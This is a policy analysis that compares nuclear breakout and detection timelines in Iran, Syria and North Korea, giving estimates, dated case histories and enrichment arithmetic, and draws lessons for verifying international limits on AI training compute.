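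Iran sharply increased production in December 2024, when it began feeding uranium enriched to 20 percent instead of 5 percent into two cascades at Fordow. Its stock of 60 percent uranium grew from 274.8 kilograms in February 2025 to 408.6 on May 17, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). That is about 41 kilograms a month, or roughly one significant quantity. In June 2025 an analyst quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* (2025) said experts broadly agreed that breakout would take about a week or less.

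Inspectors would probably have detected a breakout quickly at the known plants. The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* stresses that they had regular access even when breakout time was close to zero. Iran had also agreed in December 2024 to more frequent and thorough inspections at Fordow. But if breakout takes a week, governments have only five days to respond even if an inspector notices it on the second day. The Congressional Research Service, like Acton, thought Iran would probably use secret plants rather than the known ones.

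### From bomb material to a usable weapon

A bomb also needs a core of uranium metal, explosives to compress it and a means of starting the chain reaction at the right moment. Estimates of the time to a weapon vary far more than estimates of breakout time. The weapon estimates below come from Albright and colleagues and from three accounts of what US and Israeli officials believed. The first account is *Disruption or Dismantlement*, written soon after the strikes at CSIS, a Washington think tank. The second is a Reuters story from May 2026, carried by the Miami Herald as *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. The third is an article in The Jerusalem Post.

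| Who estimated | When | Goal | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US intelligence (CSIS) | Before the June 2025 strikes | Deliverable weapon | 1–2 weeks for the uranium, at least 3 months for the weapon |
| US intelligence (Miami Herald) | Before the strikes | Bomb, including its uranium | 3–6 months |
| Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service (CSIS) | Before the strikes | Crude device | 15 days |
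| Albright and colleagues | March 2025 | Crude weapon or underground test | 6 months |
| Albright and colleagues | March 2025 | Facilities for producing missile warheads in series | 2 years |
| US intelligence (Miami Herald) | After the strikes | Bomb, including its uranium | 9–12 months |
| Israeli defense officials (The Jerusalem Post) | After the strikes | Weapon, after rebuilding what the strikes destroyed | About 2 years |

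According to CSIS, the US and Israeli estimates before the strikes differed mainly because American analysts tended to estimate how long Iran would need to build a weapon it could deliver to a target, while Israeli analysts estimated the time needed for a rudimentary device. The two governments shared much of their intelligence, including signs that Iranian scientists were exploring a faster, cruder design. The Americans wanted more conclusive evidence before deciding that Iran was building a weapon, but the Israelis put more weight on early warning, especially after failing to foresee the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023.

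Different goals can't fully explain the gap between the estimates, since Albright and colleagues also considered a crude device and estimated six months. FDD's *Steps to Weaponization* (2025) also gives six months, but it draws on Albright's research and so isn't independent support. Mossad's 15 days seems possible only if Iran had already made and tested nearly all the other parts.

After the strikes, Israeli defense officials gave a longer estimate than the Americans. They counted the time needed to rebuild all the bombed parts of the program, arguing that enriched uranium was of little use without them. Some Israeli critics still thought Iran could quickly build a bomb, within months. Both official Israeli estimates supported the case for the strikes, since the short one made the strikes look urgent and the long one made them look effective. Neither estimate is necessarily wrong, but this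 is a reason to check what each one includes.

Iran could work on the weapon while enriching uranium. Iran Watch points out that it could make the other components on a laboratory scale, which would be hard to detect. The time to a bomb is therefore the time the slower of the two tasks takes, plus final assembly. When Iran halted its crash weapons program in 2003, uranium was the slower part, and Albright and colleagues think Iran still needed at least a few more years to produce enough. By 2025, producing the uranium would have taken days, while building the weapon would have taken months.

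The strikes slowed the weapon work too. They damaged facilities at Isfahan for turning uranium gas into metal, and Israel killed several senior nuclear scientists. Albright told Reuters that the killings had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended.

### What is known in late 2026

The IAEA hasn't been inside the bombed sites since June 2025. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again from February 28, 2026, until a truce in April. In November Iran told the agency that talks on restoring inspections couldn't go ahead under the threat of further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but it runs on Russian uranium enriched to only 4.5 percent.

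News reports usually put Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) notes that this is an estimate for June 13, 2025, the day the Israeli attacks began. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) says that the IAEA can't report the stock's present size, location or chemical form, or the condition of the centrifuges. A current breakout calculation therefore lacks its two main inputs, the size of the stock and the state of the centrifuges.

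Most estimates place much of the uranium in tunnels at Isfahan. The institute thinks 265 to 287 kilograms may be there and up to 80 at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz, according to Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Reuters reported in May that the IAEA believed the tunnels held about half of the stock. The cylinders holding the uranium are about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move them without heavy equipment if it could reach them.

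US intelligence agencies believe that Iran can reach the uranium at Isfahan through a very narrow opening. American officials say they watch the site constantly and are highly confident that they would notice an attempt to remove it. That confidence doesn't cover any uranium Iran moved earlier. On the first day of the Israeli attacks, Iran's foreign minister told the head of the IAEA that Iran had taken special measures to protect its nuclear material. The IAEA head understood this to mean that Iran had moved it.

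In May 2026, after two months of renewed war, the US still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb. The later American attacks had concentrated on conventional military targets, and as far as anyone knew, Iran still had its uranium. The estimate is the time Iran would need, not a predicted date, so it doesn't get shorter with each month that passes after June 2025.

CSIS estimated only how long Iran would need to make the material for one bomb. If Iran could use its whole stock of enriched uranium and had stored enough centrifuges elsewhere, this would take one to three months, including about six weeks to install nine cascades and only 5 to 10 days to enrich the uranium. If Iran had lost its 20 and 60 percent enriched uranium, it would need at least 6 to 12 months. The steps CSIS lists for this second case add up to between 9 and 17 months if done one after another,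 so the 6-to-12-month estimate requires a lot of overlap between them.

Iran Watch calculated how long secret plants of various sizes would need to make material for five bombs, allowing 20 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium for each:

| Centrifuges in the plant | From 60% uranium | From 5% uranium | From natural uranium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,132 | 15 days | 5 months | 1 year 4 months |
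| 1,566 | 29 days | 10 months | 2 years 9 months |
| 1,044 | 45 days | 1 year 3 months | 4 years 2 months |

The smallest of these plants would take up about as much floor space as two and a half basketball courts. The times don't include building the plant and installing the machines, which would take longer than enriching the 60 percent uranium. They also depend on a guess about how many centrifuges Iran has, because the IAEA hasn't been able to monitor centrifuge production since early 2021. If Iran secretly made 10 percent more centrifuges than it installed at its known plants from then until May 2025, it would have about 1,300 spare machines.

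Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Gulf News, November 2026) reports that there is no verified evidence that Iran has used the absence of inspectors to move toward a bomb. A former adviser to Iran's supreme leader said that month that Iran might enrich to 90 percent for propulsion systems, but this wasn't an official decision. Western officials still think a secret weapons effort is more likely now than before June 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited in OdishaBytes' *Report Challenges White House Claim That Strikes Fully Degraded Iran’s Nuclear Programme*.

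The 2025 strikes seem to have increased Iran's completion time by about half a year, but they also ended the inspections that would have shortened detection time. Before the strikes, inspectors would have found a breakout attempt at Fordow within days or weeks, whereas finding a new plant with a thousand centrifuges depends on satellites, informants and luck. Response time may have fallen, since Iran has lost many of its air defenses and its enemies have shown that they will attack. It is unclear whether the detection window is now wider or narrower.

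### How far installed chips resemble enriched uranium

A state with a large fleet of working AI chips is in a position somewhat like Iran's in June 2025. It has already spent years building data centers, buying chips and securing power, so the training run itself can be short. A run the size of Grok 4's takes 145 days on 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2025 capacity at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which could finish the same run in about nine days if they could all work on it together. That would be close to Iran's breakout time, but a real fleet is spread over many sites and can't easily be combined into one cluster.

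In a strict comparison, chips correspond to centrifuges, since both do the work. Iran's centrifuges had already done most of the work on its 60 percent enriched uranium, leaving less than 3 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. A new training run has to perform all its operations from the beginning, however long the chips have been running. The closest AI equivalent of enriched uranium is a finished model whose weights the state can train further, because only post-training then remains.

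AI developers also do some of the work in advance, through experiments that show which data and settings to use. But by Denain and Wu's figures for three companies, final training runs were still 10 to 23 percent of research computing, a much larger share than the last enrichment step takes of all enrichment work.

Stored centrifuges can shorten breakout time even without a stock of enriched uranium. According to Iran International, Albright estimated in May 2025 that restoring the limits of the 2015 deal would give a breakout time of only 4.5 months instead of 12, because Iran now had better centrifuges and more experience. He wanted Iran to destroy the extra centrifuges instead of storing them. An AI agreement that left chips in storage or under monitoring would have the same weakness, although chips lose their value as newer ones appear, while enriched uranium lasts as long as its containers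 do.

The nuclear comparison fails most clearly on civilian use. Iran had little civilian need for so much 60 percent uranium, and the IAEA regularly pointed out that no other country without nuclear weapons produced any. The stock itself was a warning, and governments could demand that Iran dilute it or ship it abroad. AI chips are legal, and owning a million of them isn't evidence that a country plans to break an agreement. A country that gave them up would also lose the services that run on them.

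A diversion of chips is also harder to notice than a diversion of uranium because it can look like normal use. If a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents put 100,000 of them on a prohibited run, it would be redirecting about 6 percent of its capacity. The chips could use about as much electricity as before and return to their usual work as soon as the run ended.

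## Iran's undeclared enrichment plants: Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan

Iran started building its enrichment complex at Natanz without telling the IAEA, and later did the same at Fordow. Inspectors were watching both sites closely in early 2025. In June 2025 Iran announced a third plant, at Isfahan, which no inspector has yet seen. The three histories give an idea of how long outsiders take to find a hidden plant and how long they then take to act.

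### When a state has to declare a plant

Building an enrichment plant in secret isn't automatically a violation. Under the IAEA's original rule, called Code 3.1, a state normally had to provide design information at least 180 days before a new plant was due to receive nuclear material. The modified rule requires it as soon as the state decides to build. Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003, went back to the original in 2007, applied the modified rule again under the 2015 nuclear deal, and stopped in February 2021. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) rejects such unilateral changes and notes that no other country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement refuses to apply the modified rule.

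The old rule lets a state finish almost the whole plant before it has to tell anyone. When outsiders exposed Natanz in 2002, its centrifuges held no uranium, so Iran could argue that it had not yet needed to declare the site. Its case was much weaker for the uranium compounds it had imported from China in 1991 and never reported. An AI agreement would face the same choice about when data centers must be reported. A duty to report a data center when planning starts would give inspectors far more time than a duty to report it shortly before the chips are switched on.

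### Natanz: found before the public heard of it

Iran began its centrifuge program in 1985, according to Iran Watch, and is thought to have received enrichment technology from the black-market network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Construction at Natanz began in 2000 according to the Carnegie Endowment (2003), or in 2001 according to Iran Watch.

The public learned of Natanz in August 2002 from the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an umbrella organization of dissident groups that often gets credit for discovering the site. In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis argues that the council only passed on what American intelligence already knew. His main evidence is a December 2002 trade-press report by Mark Hibbs. Western officials told Hibbs that American analysts had been growing more suspicious of Natanz for about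 a year, based on satellite images and information about Iran's purchases. About six months before Hibbs's report, the United States had given the IAEA the site's exact coordinates, and a handful of the agency's staff had begun to study commercial satellite photos.

That would mean the US had suspicions by late 2001 and fairly good evidence by mid-2002, a month or two before the announcement. An IAEA board record (2003) gives a slightly different date, September 2002, for when information about Iran's new plants reached the agency's staff. However, Lewis notes that Mohamed ElBaradei, who then headed the agency, confirmed the six-month figure to the Associated Press. The record may refer to a later or more formal report.

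American officials had a reason to exaggerate what they had known. In February 2004, when the CIA was being criticized for its mistakes about Iraq, its director, George Tenet, denied that revelations about Iran had surprised the agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Saw No Imminent Threat in Iraq*. Hibbs's report is better evidence of what they knew because he published it more than a year before that dispute. It is less clear who told the dissidents. Lewis suspects a leak of the American information, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence was the source.

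The announcement also wrongly described Natanz as a site for producing nuclear fuel. The Institute for Science and International Security used the dissidents' rough directions to find the site in a commercial satellite archive. In December 2002 it published an image taken on September 16 and said the site might be a centrifuge plant. Even with the directions, the public waited four months after the announcement for a plausible account of what Iran was building there.

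ElBaradei asked Iran about Natanz in September 2002, and Iran agreed to a visit, according to a summary in Daily Alert. Iran then canceled the first date, and he didn't arrive until February 21, 2003. That was six months after the public announcement and about eight months after the IAEA received the coordinates. The Arms Control Association reported that the plant was more advanced than the IAEA had realized.

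*The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003) reports that the visitors saw a pilot plant with about 160 centrifuges connected in a cascade and parts for another 1,000. The cascade contained no uranium. Two underground halls, each about 190 by 170 meters, were still under construction.

Natanz was therefore years from producing bomb material. At the IR-1's 0.8 SWU a year, 160 machines would have needed

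4,800 SWU ÷ (160 × 0.8 SWU a year) = 37.5 years

to make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium. With the other 1,000 machines installed, the time would have been about five years. The finished halls were another matter. Albright and Hinderstein estimated from their floor area that they could hold 50,000 centrifuges, and even IR-1s in that number could have done the job in about six weeks.

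Outsiders could learn much less from satellite images about the centrifuges at Natanz than about the building. Albright and Hinderstein assumed up to 5 SWU per centrifuge and estimated a capacity of up to 250,000 SWU a year. With IR-1 centrifuges, the capacity would have been about 40,000 SWU a year. They called their estimate rough, but a sixfold error shows how uncertain the capacity remained even after outsiders had found, photographed and walked through the site.

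### Four years from exposure to sanctions

The exposure of Natanz influenced Iran well before the UN imposed any sanctions. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, and it halted its crash weapons program late that year. The American invasion of Iraq may have mattered as much. But according to Iran Watch, Iran's leaders split the nuclear program into an open part, which included Natanz, and a smaller secret part that continued some weapons research, and they chose not to reveal Fordow.

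The formal process took much longer:

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| September 2003 | IAEA board demands that Iran cooperate |
| October 2003 | Iran agrees to suspend enrichment |
| June 2004 | Board rebukes Iran |
| September 2005 | Board finds Iran in non-compliance |
| February 2006 | Board refers Iran to the UN Security Council |
| April 2006 | Iran announces that it has enriched uranium to 3.6 percent |
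| July 2006 | Resolution 1696 makes suspension legally binding, without sanctions |
| December 2006 | Resolution 1737 imposes the first sanctions, on nuclear and missile trade and on the assets of people and companies involved |
| 2007–2008 | Resolutions 1747 and 1803 add sanctions; 1835 repeats the demands |
| June 2010 | Resolution 1929 greatly expands the sanctions |
| July 2015 | Resolution 2231 provides for lifting the sanctions under the nuclear deal |
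| September 2025 | The earlier resolutions come back into force, though Iran denies that this is valid |

The first sanctions came 52 months after Natanz was publicly exposed. The IAEA board took 37 of those months to find Iran in non-compliance. Iran had agreed to suspend enrichment, and governments were trying to make the agreement last. But Iran gave the agency incomplete and sometimes inconsistent declarations in 2004 and 2005, and it continued or resumed work that the IAEA considered part of enrichment. Iran announced its first success with enrichment eight months before the first sanctions.

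The sanctions didn't stop the program either. Iran went from a single pilot cascade in 2003 to more than 18,000 installed centrifuges ten years later, and inspectors observed nearly all of that growth. The discovery of Natanz made the plant much harder to use secretly but did not remove Iran's ability to enrich uranium.

### Fordow: watched for years

Iran built Fordow inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA that construction began in the second half of 2007, but satellite images show work at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Iran Watch describes Fordow as part of the secret weapons program and already under construction in 2003. Early tunneling would not have proved that Iran was building an enrichment plant, so 2006 is a reasonable date to measure detection from, though work on the plant may have started earlier.

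US President Barack Obama and the leaders of France and Britain announced the discovery of the Fordow site on September 25, 2009. American officials said that day that they had known about the site for several years and had waited to disclose it until they had a strong case that it was an enrichment plant. No public record shows when Western intelligence services became sure that it was.

The explanation is plausible because a tunnel has many possible uses, and Iran could have denied everything or claimed a civilian purpose if the Americans had gone public too soon. Silence also helps a government that is considering an attack. Satellites can easily spot antiaircraft batteries, according to Saether's article in The National Interest, so a country may leave a secret plant undefended until someone exposes it.

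Governments that find a covert plant can safely wait to disclose it only if they are confident of noticing the last steps before production. At Fordow they had a fairly large margin, because Iran still had to bring in thousands of centrifuges and a supply of uranium. But by the time they disclosed the plant, several years had passed in which they might have stopped its construction.

Iran had written to the IAEA about the plant on September 21, four days before the announcement. A senior American official said Iran did so only because it knew that US intelligence had found the site. Inter Press Service disputed this, reporting that American intelligence didn't know why Iran had come forward. According to the news agency, Iran had built Fordow as insurance against an American air attack and, if the danger passed, intended to declare it six months before bringing in nuclear material. The letter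 would then be a sign that Iran was less worried about an attack than in early 2007.

On that reading, Fordow might never have operated in secret. But it was undeclared for at least two years, and the IAEA considered Iran to have broken its obligations by not reporting its decision to build the plant. The dispute makes little difference to detection time, because Western governments had found the plant before Iran wrote the letter.

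IAEA inspectors first visited Fordow in late October 2009, about a month after the announcement. The plant was at an advanced stage of construction, with many of its pipes and centrifuge mountings in place but no centrifuges. It had room for about 3,000, which could have provided about 2,400 SWU a year if they were IR-1s. At that rate, producing enough material for one bomb would have taken two years from natural uranium, or seven and a half months from uranium already enriched to 4.5 percent. The plant was therefore most useful for a weapon if Iran also took enriched uranium from Natanz. Inspectors were monitoring Natanz, so keeping Fordow secret wouldn't have been enough to hide the effort.

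Resolution 1929 followed in June 2010, nearly nine months after the announcement. It was a response both to Fordow and to Iran's enrichment of uranium to 20 percent at Natanz, which had begun in the meantime. The sanctions did not prevent Iran from starting enrichment at Fordow in December 2011, more than two years after the world had learned of the plant. Iran produced 20 percent enriched uranium there until January 2014, when it stopped under an interim agreement. The 2015 deal barred all enrichment at Fordow for 15 years, but Iran resumed it in late 2019.

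### Isfahan: declared but never inspected

Iran was the first to disclose the third plant publicly. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA board again found Iran in non-compliance, and Iran responded by announcing that it had built a new enrichment plant and would soon equip it. Dawn's *IAEA points to fresh Iran enrichment site at Isfahan* (2025) reported that Iran didn't say where the plant was. A week later Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, named Isfahan as the location.

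The IAEA asked for immediate access, and Iran agreed to a visit on June 13. Israel began bombing that morning, and the agency canceled the inspection. In February 2026 it asked again, offering to examine the plant's design in Tehran if a visit to the site was impossible. Iran replied that the plant had been attacked, and hadn't granted either request by the end of that month. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, and the agency stopped its inspections throughout the country. When it returned to the Bushehr power plant in June, it still didn't know where the Isfahan enrichment plant was, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

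Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes from the latest confidential report, dated November 13, 2026. Seventeen months after Iran declared the plant, the IAEA doesn't know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency is "increasingly concerned" that Iran hasn't let it inspect the plant or see the design. At a board meeting six days after the report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling. They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from reaching the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

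Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in a network of tunnels at Isfahan that the United States and Israel had bombed. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* also places it there. The IAEA thinks Iran keeps much of its uranium enriched to 60 percent in the same tunnels, so a working plant would have its best feed material close by.

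There is less agreement on what the plant contains. In March 2026 Grossi said it was underground and might be an empty hall, have concrete pads ready for centrifuges, or have some centrifuges already installed, according to Dawn. In September 2025 the institute had judged that the plant did not appear ready to operate, according to Iran International. The strikes had destroyed tunnel entrances and ventilation, though Iran had reopened limited access to at least one entrance. By February 2026 the IAEA could see vehicles regularly going to and from the tunnels in commercial satellite images, but it couldn't tell what they were for.

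Even if the hall was empty in September 2025, it may no longer be empty in December 2026. CSIS estimated that Iran would need about six weeks to install nine cascades if it had enough centrifuges in storage. The 15 months between those dates also far exceed the IAEA's one-month goal for detecting a diversion of highly enriched uranium, which the agency was still using when it wrote to Iran in July 2025.

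Of the three sites, Isfahan poses the problem most like the one AI inspectors would face with a large data center. Satellites can show that a site exists and is in use, but not what happens inside.

### How detection and response times compare

Response times for Natanz and Fordow depend heavily on which response is counted. The table below gives the time from detection to an agreed halt in enrichment and to new UN sanctions. It counts Natanz as detected in mid-2002, when the IAEA received the site's coordinates, and Fordow as detected when it was announced in September 2009, the latest possible date of detection.

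| Plant | Detection time | Response time to a halt | Response time to new UN sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natanz | 6 months to 2½ years | 16 months (October 2003) | 4½ years (December 2006) |
| Fordow | At most 3 to 4 years | At least 4 years 4 months (January 2014, 20 percent enrichment only) | At least 9 months (June 2010) |
| Isfahan | Unknown, because the start of construction is unknown | No agreed halt | No new sanctions over the plant |

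Israel attacked a day after Iran declared the Isfahan plant, but a campaign of that size takes too long to prepare for the declaration to have caused it. The return of UN sanctions in September 2025 wasn't a response to the plant either.

All three plants were exposed early. At the time, Natanz had one test cascade running without uranium, Fordow had no centrifuges, and Isfahan, according to Iran, still needed equipment. This record is encouraging for efforts to detect secret programs, but it excludes any plants that nobody has found. Early detection also depended on slow construction, which gave intelligence services years to notice digging or purchases, or to find people willing to talk.

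Response usually took longer than detection, though not by every measure. At Natanz, UN sanctions took longer than detection, while the 2003 suspension took about as long as detection. At Fordow, sanctions appear to have taken less time than detection only if Western intelligence services became certain in 2009. If work began in mid-2006 and they had good evidence before mid-2008, the response took longer. In either case, about four years passed from the start of work in 2006 to new sanctions, and about seven and a half until Iran stopped making 20 percent uranium there.

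Even the shortest response in the table, nine months, is longer than the 145 days that a run the size of Grok 4's would take on 100,000 H100s. A state that already had the chips would finish training before the response, even if outsiders detected the run on its first day. A late response could still limit Iran's program because centrifuges have to keep running to produce more material, and Iran stopped some of them in 2003 and 2014. If a state's chips were stopped only after a training run finished, it would still have the model.

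## Syria's reactor and North Korea's enrichment plant: one destroyed, one left running

After Iran's plants were discovered, governments spent years on negotiation and sanctions. When Israel found a secret reactor in Syria, it bombed the building within six months. American intelligence knew about North Korea's enrichment program by 2002, and nobody has stopped it. Outsiders got good evidence of the Syrian and North Korean projects only years after work had begun, so the difference in outcome comes from how other governments responded.

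### Six years without proof

Syria began building the reactor in 2001 at Al Kibar, in the eastern desert near the Euphrates. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes what American officials knew and when. They thought Syria's nuclear cooperation with North Korea had begun around 1997, based partly on older information they understood only later. By 2003 they judged the contacts were probably nuclear, but they didn't know what the two countries were building or where. In 2005 they received signs of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region, and a search of satellite images turned up a large, unexplained building.

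Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA in 2007, dates the sighting slightly earlier. According to Ynet's *Ex-CIA director*, his notes show that the US satellite imagery agency marked the site as "enigmatic" in 2004. That year another agency intercepted messages from the area to North Korea, in a code the CIA couldn't break. Both accounts can be true if image analysts noticed the building before anyone connected it with North Korea.

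The Syrians hid the features that analysts use to recognize a reactor. They built theirs in a canyon and added thin outer walls and a false roof, because the bare reactor hall looked like North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. The cooling water came from an underground tank, and no power lines ran from the building. By the time the Americans had a good satellite image, the Syrians had finished the outside.

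Syria also kept the reactor secret from most of its own officials. General Muhammad Suleiman ran the project outside the regular armed forces and sent his orders in sealed envelopes by motorcycle, according to Ynet. Even the army's chief of staff reportedly didn't know about it.

Israel was later than the United States to notice anything. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), which draws on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials, reports that Israel picked up signs of renewed nuclear activity only toward the end of 2006. In early March 2007, Mossad agents copied files from the computer of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, while he was in Vienna. The files included roughly three dozen color photographs from inside the building, some showing North Korean workers.

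Detection therefore took about six years from the start of construction, and it happened because one official traveled with incriminating files. Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that often only human sources can get close enough to learn what is happening inside a facility. The Mossad had missed Al Kibar too, although its later director Tamir Pardo called the case a resounding failure by the Americans, according to The Forward's *Israel’s Secret Raid On Syria’s North Korean-Made Nuclear Reactor*.

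### Six months from the photographs to the air strike

Israel's response took 182 days, counted from the day the Mossad showed its findings to Prime Minister Ehud Olmert. Makovsky's dates divide it as follows:

| Period in 2007 | Days | Main events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 8 to April 18 | 41 | Israel briefs its own leaders and plans in secret |
| April 18 to June 17 | 60 | Israel informs the United States, and the CIA checks the evidence |
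| June 17 to July 13 | 26 | President George W. Bush and his advisers debate, then choose diplomacy |
| July 13 to September 6 | 55 | Israel prepares an attack, its security cabinet debates, and aircraft bomb the reactor |

The CIA spent its two months making sure the photographs were genuine. Analysts matched windows, doors and ducts in them against satellite images and built a computer model of the reactor. Hayden also gave the material to a separate team and told it to argue that the building was something else. That team concluded that the building was either a reactor or a fake one.

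The intelligence agencies then gave Bush four conclusions. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear matters, and medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build it. They also believed that the reactor was for a weapons program, but had low confidence in this because they hadn't found the rest of the program, such as a plant for extracting plutonium or work on a warhead.

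In July Bush decided to send Syrian President Bashar al-Assad an ultimatum to dismantle the reactor under the supervision of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Olmert thought Assad would stall until the reactor was running. Elliott Abrams, an American official, told Makovsky that Assad could also have used the warning to install air defenses or put a kindergarten next to the site.

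Israel decided to act alone. It had waited 86 days for Bush's answer and had used some of that time to prepare. In June a special forces unit went within a mile of the site to take photographs and soil samples. The security cabinet voted for an attack on September 5, and shortly after midnight eight aircraft dropped 17 tons of explosives on the reactor.

### Why the start of operation set the deadline

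By early August 2007, Syria had finished the pump house and the pipeline to the river. American officials could see no unfinished work from the outside and thought Syria could start the reactor at any time, although it probably needed weeks or months of further testing. After his inspectors finally examined the site, Rafael Grossi of the IAEA agreed that the reactor had been "almost completed" (Murphy 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*).

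Starting the reactor wouldn't have given Syria a bomb right away. A reactor of this type makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. The Americans thought Al Kibar was about the size of the Yongbyon reactor, which produces around 25 megawatts. A significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kilograms, would then take

8,000 g ÷ (25 MW × 0.9 g per MW per day) ≈ 356 days at full power

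After that, the spent fuel would have had to cool before Syria could extract the plutonium, so Syria was well over a year from having bomb material when Israel attacked.

The deadline came so much earlier because a running reactor builds up highly radioactive material. Al Kibar stood less than a kilometer from the Euphrates, and bombing it after startup could have contaminated the river. Hudson Institute's *Red Light Green Light*, a review of a book about the raid, describes an attack as impossible once the fuel was loaded. That is slightly too strict, because fresh natural uranium is only weakly radioactive and the danger grows as the reactor runs. Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, argued that a careful strike soon after startup would still be safe for the river. Olmert argued against him at length, and the cabinet chose not to wait for startup.

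A detection window can therefore close long before a project reaches its goal, if stopping the project would do too much damage. AI data centers have a similar turning point, even without a radioactive core, because developers can save a partly trained model and continue training it elsewhere.

### The missing fuel

In 2007 the CIA hadn't found any place where Syria could make fuel for its reactor at Al Kibar. In Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), Jeffrey Lewis couldn't understand why the absence of a known fuel plant or plutonium plant had reassured anyone. He suggested that the intelligence agencies might not have known where the plants were. After working on Al Kibar, the analysts had a commemorative coin made with the words "No core/No war", which Lewis explains as the two aims they had supported, keeping the reactor from operating and avoiding a wider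 conflict.

His suspicion about the fuel was correct. Assad fell in December 2024, and in July 2026 Syria's new government told the IAEA about an undeclared store of nuclear material. According to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, inspectors found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, including 55 tons in fuel rods, and established that Syria had made the reactor's fuel itself. The Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tons, so Syria had enough for a full load. The date Syria made the rods isn't public. If they were ready by September 2007, the reactor was closer to starting than it seemed when no fuel had been found.

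There is also some new evidence on plutonium extraction. The IAEA linked Al Kibar to a place meant for "planned reprocessing activities", according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). But the Institute for Science and International Security said the full scope of the reprocessing project and the extent of North Korea's help were still unknown, according to *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026).

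The IAEA took far longer than Israel to get good evidence. Syria blew up the ruins in October 2007 and buried them. It refused the agency's request for access in 2008, and the IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. The agency's board closed the matter on September 9, 2026, nineteen years after the air strike, according to Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026). Yukiya Amano, who headed the IAEA in 2011, regretted that Israel had bombed the site before inspectors could see it. Hansen replies that this assumes Syria would have let them in.

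The attack also left much of the program's material intact. Israel had been watching Site 99, where the Assad government stored material from the reactor project, and bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials in the new government said they hadn't known there was nuclear material inside.

### North Korea: known in 2002, on display in 2010

By the late 1990s, American analysts suspected that North Korea was working on uranium enrichment. The country had cooperated since 1993 with A. Q. Khan, who also supplied Iran, and received about two dozen centrifuges from him around 2000. In 2000, President Bill Clinton declined to certify to Congress that North Korea wasn't trying to acquire enrichment technology.

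The evidence became much stronger in 2002, when American intelligence learned that North Korea was seeking large quantities of centrifuge materials. In November the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough weapons-grade uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by mid-decade, but it did not say where the plant was.

The United States had already confronted North Korea about its enrichment program in October 2002, through an envoy, James Kelly, who visited Pyongyang. The Americans said North Korean officials admitted to the program, but North Korea later denied having done so. The United States and its partners then stopped the fuel oil deliveries that North Korea had been receiving under a 1994 agreement in return for freezing its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon.

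North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and restarted the reactor. It also extracted plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods that the agency had been monitoring in storage. Like Iran's 60 percent uranium, the rods were the product of years of earlier work. On October 9, 2006, four years after Kelly's visit, North Korea tested its first nuclear device, which probably used plutonium.

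The confrontation was about enrichment, but it ended the freeze on a plutonium program that was much closer to a bomb. North Korea might have broken the freeze later anyway. Still, a government that reveals what it knows but cannot stop the program can lead the other side to finish sooner.

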